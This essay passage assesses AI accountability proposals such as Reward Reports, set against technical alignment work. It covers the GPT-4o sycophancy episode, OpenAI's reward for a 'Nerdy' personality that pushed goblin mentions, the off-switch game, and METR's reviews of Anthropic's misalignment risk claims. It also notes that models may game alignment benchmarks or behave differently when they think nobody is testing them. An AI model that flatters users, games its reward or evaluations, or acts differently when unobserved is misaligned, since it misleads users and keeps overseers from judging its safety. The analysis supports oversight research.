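A report completed before the launch might have helped by making the designers list sycophancy as a known failure mode and admit that they had no measure for it. Outsiders would also have learned that users' votes now fed the reward, and some would have recognised the danger. ChatGPT users vote on answers to their own prompts, and Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer.

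But a report could not have measured the sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so a field-by-field description might have looked fine too. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users in the trial liked it. A report could have recorded the testers' doubts, but it wouldn't have given them a veto. The episode also lasted only about three and a half days by Lambert's count, which is too short for periodic review of a report to have helped.

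Lambert co-wrote the Reward Reports paper, but in his post he called for every leading developer to publish a different document, one like OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so readers could tell that the update was a mistake and not a policy. However, it did not describe the signals OpenAI was rewarding, which encouraged sycophancy. A Reward Report would describe those signals.

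### Declared rewards and inferred ones

The format seems better suited to slow failures, such as one that OpenAI disclosed a year later, in which its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the company found the first clue to the cause only after GPT-5.4. A "Nerdy" personality that users could choose accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage this personality tended to score answers with creature words higher than those without.

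The habit also spread to responses without the personality. GPT-5.5 had it too, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

A dated changelog of reward signals might have helped OpenAI's staff work out sooner where to look. But they would have recorded the signal as rewarding a nerdy style, because nobody there knew that it rewarded mentions of goblins. Developers can be wrong about what a system is learning to pursue even when they report it honestly.

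Reward Reports relate to Snoswell's doctoral work on IRL, in which a researcher infers a hidden reward function from behaviour. In a Reward Report, designers declare the reward function themselves and let others dispute it. A truthful declaration is far more useful to an outsider than an inference, because the company knows which signals it used.

The goblins show why inference is still necessary. A chatbot's reward often comes from a second trained model, and Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained one to predict users' votes. Designers can say what data went into such a model, but to learn what it rewards, they have to compare its scores on different answers, as OpenAI eventually did. Methods related to IRL could therefore help outsiders test a declaration.

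This connection is an inference from Snoswell's two lines of research, and he does not appear to have drawn it himself. His biography on the Reward Reports team page mentions his doctorate in IRL and his work on accountability without linking them.

### Who would make a developer write one?

Reward Reports are voluntary, and the developer usually writes them. The format has no penalty for leaving a field blank or filling it in falsely. A report could give outsiders the explanation that accountability requires, but it would not let them impose consequences.

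In their policy paper, Gilbert and colleagues wanted Reward Reports to be part of external oversight wherever RL systems could threaten safety. Third parties would audit design choices, and people could challenge those choices in court using ideas from antitrust, tort and administrative law. If a company recorded a danger and then ignored it, its report would be evidence against it. Public authorities might also certify algorithm designers, much as they do civil engineers.

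That would give the reports force, but company lawyers would then have a reason to keep them vague. A law would have to specify which fields a developer must complete and in how much detail. The later paper, which lists Snoswell as an author, makes the more modest claim that Reward Reports are a prerequisite for reflecting on how a system behaves in society.

Another answer is to let outsiders write the reports. Lambert writes in *Deep RL Course* that companies are largely unregulated, "so the burden of documentation falls on the public". The project invited volunteers to contribute reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. BlenderBot 3 was an unusually favourable case, since Meta had released the language model and its team had helped, but the writers still couldn't find out when Meta would retrain it. Outside auditors with a legal right to information would be better placed than volunteers,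 who don't have the information, or developers, who have reasons to withhold it.

No developer appears to have adopted the format. The project organised a conference workshop where participants could try out and critique it, in the hope of producing more examples and a list of refinements. In January 2026 the Reward Reports home page listed no adopters, still advertised for interns and described the policy paper from February 2022 as "recently published". The outdated page suggests that the project has lost momentum, although someone may still maintain the repository.

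The closest thing to a Reward Report in regular use is the system card, in which a developer describes its safety tests of a new model. OpenAI said in 2025 that it published these for "big new launches". It did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update, which was a smaller release. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. A Reward Report would cover such updates too, and would also describe the reward signals, why they were chosen and how to contest them.

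OpenAI's account of the goblins comes close to a good changelog entry. It identifies the faulty reward, gives the evidence and lists the fixes. But OpenAI published it about five months after first noticing the pattern, and chose for itself when to publish and how much to reveal.

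## Where Snoswell and technical alignment researchers disagree

In his 2023 essay, Snoswell treats the choice of values as central to AI safety. The best reply from the technical side is that this choice has no effect until someone can make a system reliably pursue any chosen goal. For example, a parliament could agree on what goals an AI system should have, but the agreement would change nothing if training produced a system that pursued different goals.

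The starkest version of this argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about advanced AI. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress won't stop at the human level and that systems far beyond it will very likely pursue the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if anyone builds such systems with anything like current methods, in which case it would make no difference who had chosen the values. But they propose an aggressive policy response, so they depend on governments at least as much as Snoswell does.

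### Russell's off switch and OpenAI's automated researcher

Other technical researchers think the control problem is solvable. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes that a machine should try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are, and should learn about them from what people do. IRL is one way to learn preferences from behavior.

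*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Russell and three colleagues, showed why uncertainty might help. A robot doesn't know what an action is worth to the person it works for. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person stop it. If there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. Proposing it is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, because the person would stop the action in the bad case. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

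The robot has no reason to ask if it is certain that the action is worth +10, since acting and asking then have the same value. Its reason to ask is also weaker if the person makes mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than the value of acting at once when e is above 0.4.

In his essay, Snoswell cites "provably beneficial" systems, Russell's phrase, as an example of a vague objective. The objective in this game is exact, but only because the game has one person in it. If a taxi's route is worth +10 to the passenger and −10 to the people who live along it, the proof doesn't establish who should hold the switch. Russell knows this and spends a chapter of the book on how people differ.

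OpenAI's superalignment plan of July 2023 relied on an AI system acting as a researcher to help align more capable systems. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead the team, which had a four-year goal and was promised a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Snoswell called the plan "hare-brained" and said it kicked the "meta-ethical can" down the road, putting off the question of values.

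The team published one result that bears on Snoswell's other objection, that OpenAI would first have to align the helper. In December 2023, to imitate people supervising a system smarter than themselves, it trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. With the team's best method, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weaker model's level but below its own full ability. A weak supervisor can evidently train a strong model to perform better than the supervisor does. However, the experiment measured accuracy on questions with known answers, and a model capable of giving the right answer may still have an incentive to withhold it.

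Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which was less than a year old. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised computing power. The plan therefore ended because of OpenAI's priorities, before anyone could find out whether it worked. Snoswell's point about accountability is much more relevant here than his point about meta-ethics, because OpenAI had made a public promise that nobody outside the company could enforce.

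Technical researchers don't generally deny that somebody has to choose the values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, separated the question of how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them from the question of which values to build in. He doesn't think designers can settle either question without the other, because the method limits which values a system can hold. To choose the values, he looks for fair principles that people could accept despite their moral disagreements, which is close to what Snoswell wants from public debate. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, restricts himself to the technical problem but calls other aspects of the problem "crucially important".

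### Which problem comes first

If both sides accept that there are two problems, they can still disagree about the order. Some simple arithmetic, which neither side uses, helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that control of a system works with probability p. If it works, the outcome is worth G, which depends on the goal people chose. If it fails, the outcome is worth L, whatever they chose. The expected value is

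V = p · G + (1 − p) · L

If p is 0.9 and L is 0, choosing a better goal that raises G from 50 to 90 adds 0.9 × 40, or 36. Keeping the old goal and making control perfect adds only 0.1 × 50, or 5, so choosing a better goal should come first. If losing control would be a catastrophe, with L at −1,000, perfect control adds 0.1 × 1,050, or 105, and should come first. When a government uses AI to track dissidents, G is negative, and if L is 0, better control makes the expected outcome worse.

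So the order depends on how reliable control is, how bad its failure would be, and who is in control. On reliability, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but was very worried about future ones. His judgment would put the chatbots of November 2025 near the first case, with the second still to come.

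It may have come closer since. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after a wave of misalignment incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing RL training to improve safety. The break-in at the Australian health statistics portal shows what can happen when control fails, although it was far from a catastrophe.

Snoswell's complaint that alignment is poorly defined gets some unexpected support from Cotra, who takes the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Snoswell thinks researchers haven't said clearly what they are aiming for, whereas Cotra thinks they can't yet measure whether they have achieved it. Even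 when an aim is narrow and clear enough to test, such as a model staying out of computers it has no permission to enter, a model that passes might behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in the Biden White House, holds a view similar to Snoswell's. She has called for "thick alignment", meaning roughly that developers should judge a system against the social setting in which people use it as well as a technical specification. Snoswell would presumably agree with most of this, but he finds the alignment framing unhelpful, whereas Nelson keeps the word and broadens its meaning. Her approach seems better tactically because it gives technical researchers a reason to join in. However, it makes testing harder, since a laboratory can check whether a model left its sandbox but has no set standard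 for judging whether the model suits a society.

### Stochastic parrots and open problems

How much L matters depends on whether AI could become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In October 2025 The Conversation asked five Australian researchers about this for *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). Three, including Snoswell, answered no, and two answered yes. Snoswell wrote that current systems were still "stochastic parrots", a term that critics of language models coined for programs that string together likely words without understanding them. He called their foundation brittle, unreliable and "incompatible with reasoned thought". He described recent gains as "incremental and unsustainable", and the approach as inherently limited.

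Later results count against the claim about reasoning. In October 2026, a year after the claim, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, including several in theoretical computer science. In *Open No More*, the computer scientist Fortnow (2026) called the day of the release one "we will never forget". By the end of the month, OpenAI had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

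The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed it was true. According to Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm has a running time whose main factor is

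2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The number multiplying n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can hold. OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic then released its own paper, and two computer scientists posted simpler proofs.

The algorithm has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even its better version tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. That does little to help Snoswell, because the question is whether these systems can reason, and finding a proof that specialists had failed to find since 1999 is reasoning by any ordinary standard. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in and checking the details of one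 of his papers. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years.

Some of what Snoswell wrote still holds. He was describing the technology as it stood, and he allowed that future paradigms could change his assessment. However, the 2026 results came from companies whose earlier models he was describing, so they look more like an extension of the same approach than a new paradigm. Still, a theorem can't show that the pace of progress is sustainable.

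Snoswell has a better case on reliability. OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, and mathematics is a favourable field for AI because a computer can reject failed proofs. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that the reliability of AI agents lags far behind their capability, and that this gap protects people from a sudden AI takeover for now, though he doesn't expect it to last.

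Snoswell's essay traces the fear of extinction to the idea of a system that keeps improving itself without human input, so a more direct test is whether AI can speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

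Snoswell also claimed in the same answer that "all AI risks ultimately stem from human choices". The mathematical results don't affect this claim, because people still decide to build, train and release a system that proves theorems. Those decisions matter more when the system is more capable.

The claim doesn't support Snoswell's "no". Seyedali Mirjalili of Torrens University Australia, another of the five, also worries more about what people will do with AI than about AI acting alone, but he answered "yes" because people could use it to destroy civilisation. The claim also doesn't make technical work less necessary. Human choices are always involved when a bridge falls down, and one of them may have been to build it without knowing how much weight the steel could bear.

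In 2023 Snoswell compared the case for alignment to Pascal's wager, in which the mere possibility of heaven and hell is enough to justify belief in God. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, relies on the more ordinary risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Estimates of the risk are also much higher than a mere possibility. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University, who answered "yes" in The Conversation, cites surveys of machine learning researchers with a median of about 5% for extinction-level outcomes this century. These estimates are opinions, not measurements, and could be badly wrong. But most people would refuse to board a plane with a one in twenty chance of crashing, and their refusal would not depend on Pascal's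 argument.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Snoswell writes that a narrow focus on alignment "ignores too many pressing and potential harms". If so, talk of extinction could do damage even if the risk is real, by drawing attention away from bias or labour exploitation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, all in the United States except for 1,500 British participants.

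Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

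The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms after extinction headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | n/a | +0.12 |
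| Likelihood (1 to 10) | n/a | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they occur (1 to 10) | n/a | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 is statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. The −0.42 has an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. It is the only result in the table that favours the distraction argument, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. Participants in that study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

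This is good evidence against the idea that doomsday headlines make the public stop caring about bias or job losses. But it measures what people think just after reading five headlines. Snoswell worries at least as much about how companies, researchers and governments spend their limited money and time, which a survey of the public can't show. Australia isn't a clear example of crowding out either, because its government dropped the broad guardrails months before the break-in that led to its narrower rules for frontier models.

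Snoswell's emphasis on present harms may be useful even to people who fear extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public in a lasting way, and that concern about AI rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for advocacy or campaign organisations, so they have first-hand experience of the problem but also a stake in the answer.

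### What an auditor can find out

In his October 2025 answer, Snoswell wanted the focus to be on "oversight frameworks and responsible development". He does not seem to think this can work without technical tools. In 2024 and 2025 he belonged to a team that had won an OpenAI grant to develop ways of measuring moral competence in AI agents, which is a technical project as well as a philosophical one.

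METR's work for Anthropic shows that competent overseers can still be limited by poor tools. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. That reason won't hold as the models improve. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

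Technical alignment researchers are right that no law or institution could have fixed that last problem. Even an auditor with full legal powers needs a reliable way to tell a safe model from one that only behaves well under testing, and nobody has one.

METR's work also had limits unrelated to technical methods. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review, though it did neither. Anthropic soon began giving a METR team access like an employee's, explaining in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be "publicly accountable" but couldn't publish everything relevant.

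METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much on trust. Better science wouldn't change how much they can check, but a regulator with its own right to see the evidence might reduce the need for trust.

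The White House has since extended outside auditing to more companies. On December 3, 2026, it announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also agreed to announce by then how they will introduce controls that "monitor the alignment of models" and keep the models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. A committee of independent board members at each company should meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance.

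These commitments adopt part of Snoswell's argument, since they bring in outsiders to check what the companies do. They also depend on the technical research he considers too narrow, because a company can't monitor alignment without a way to detect misalignment. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, to put minimum internal standards in place for the new controls.
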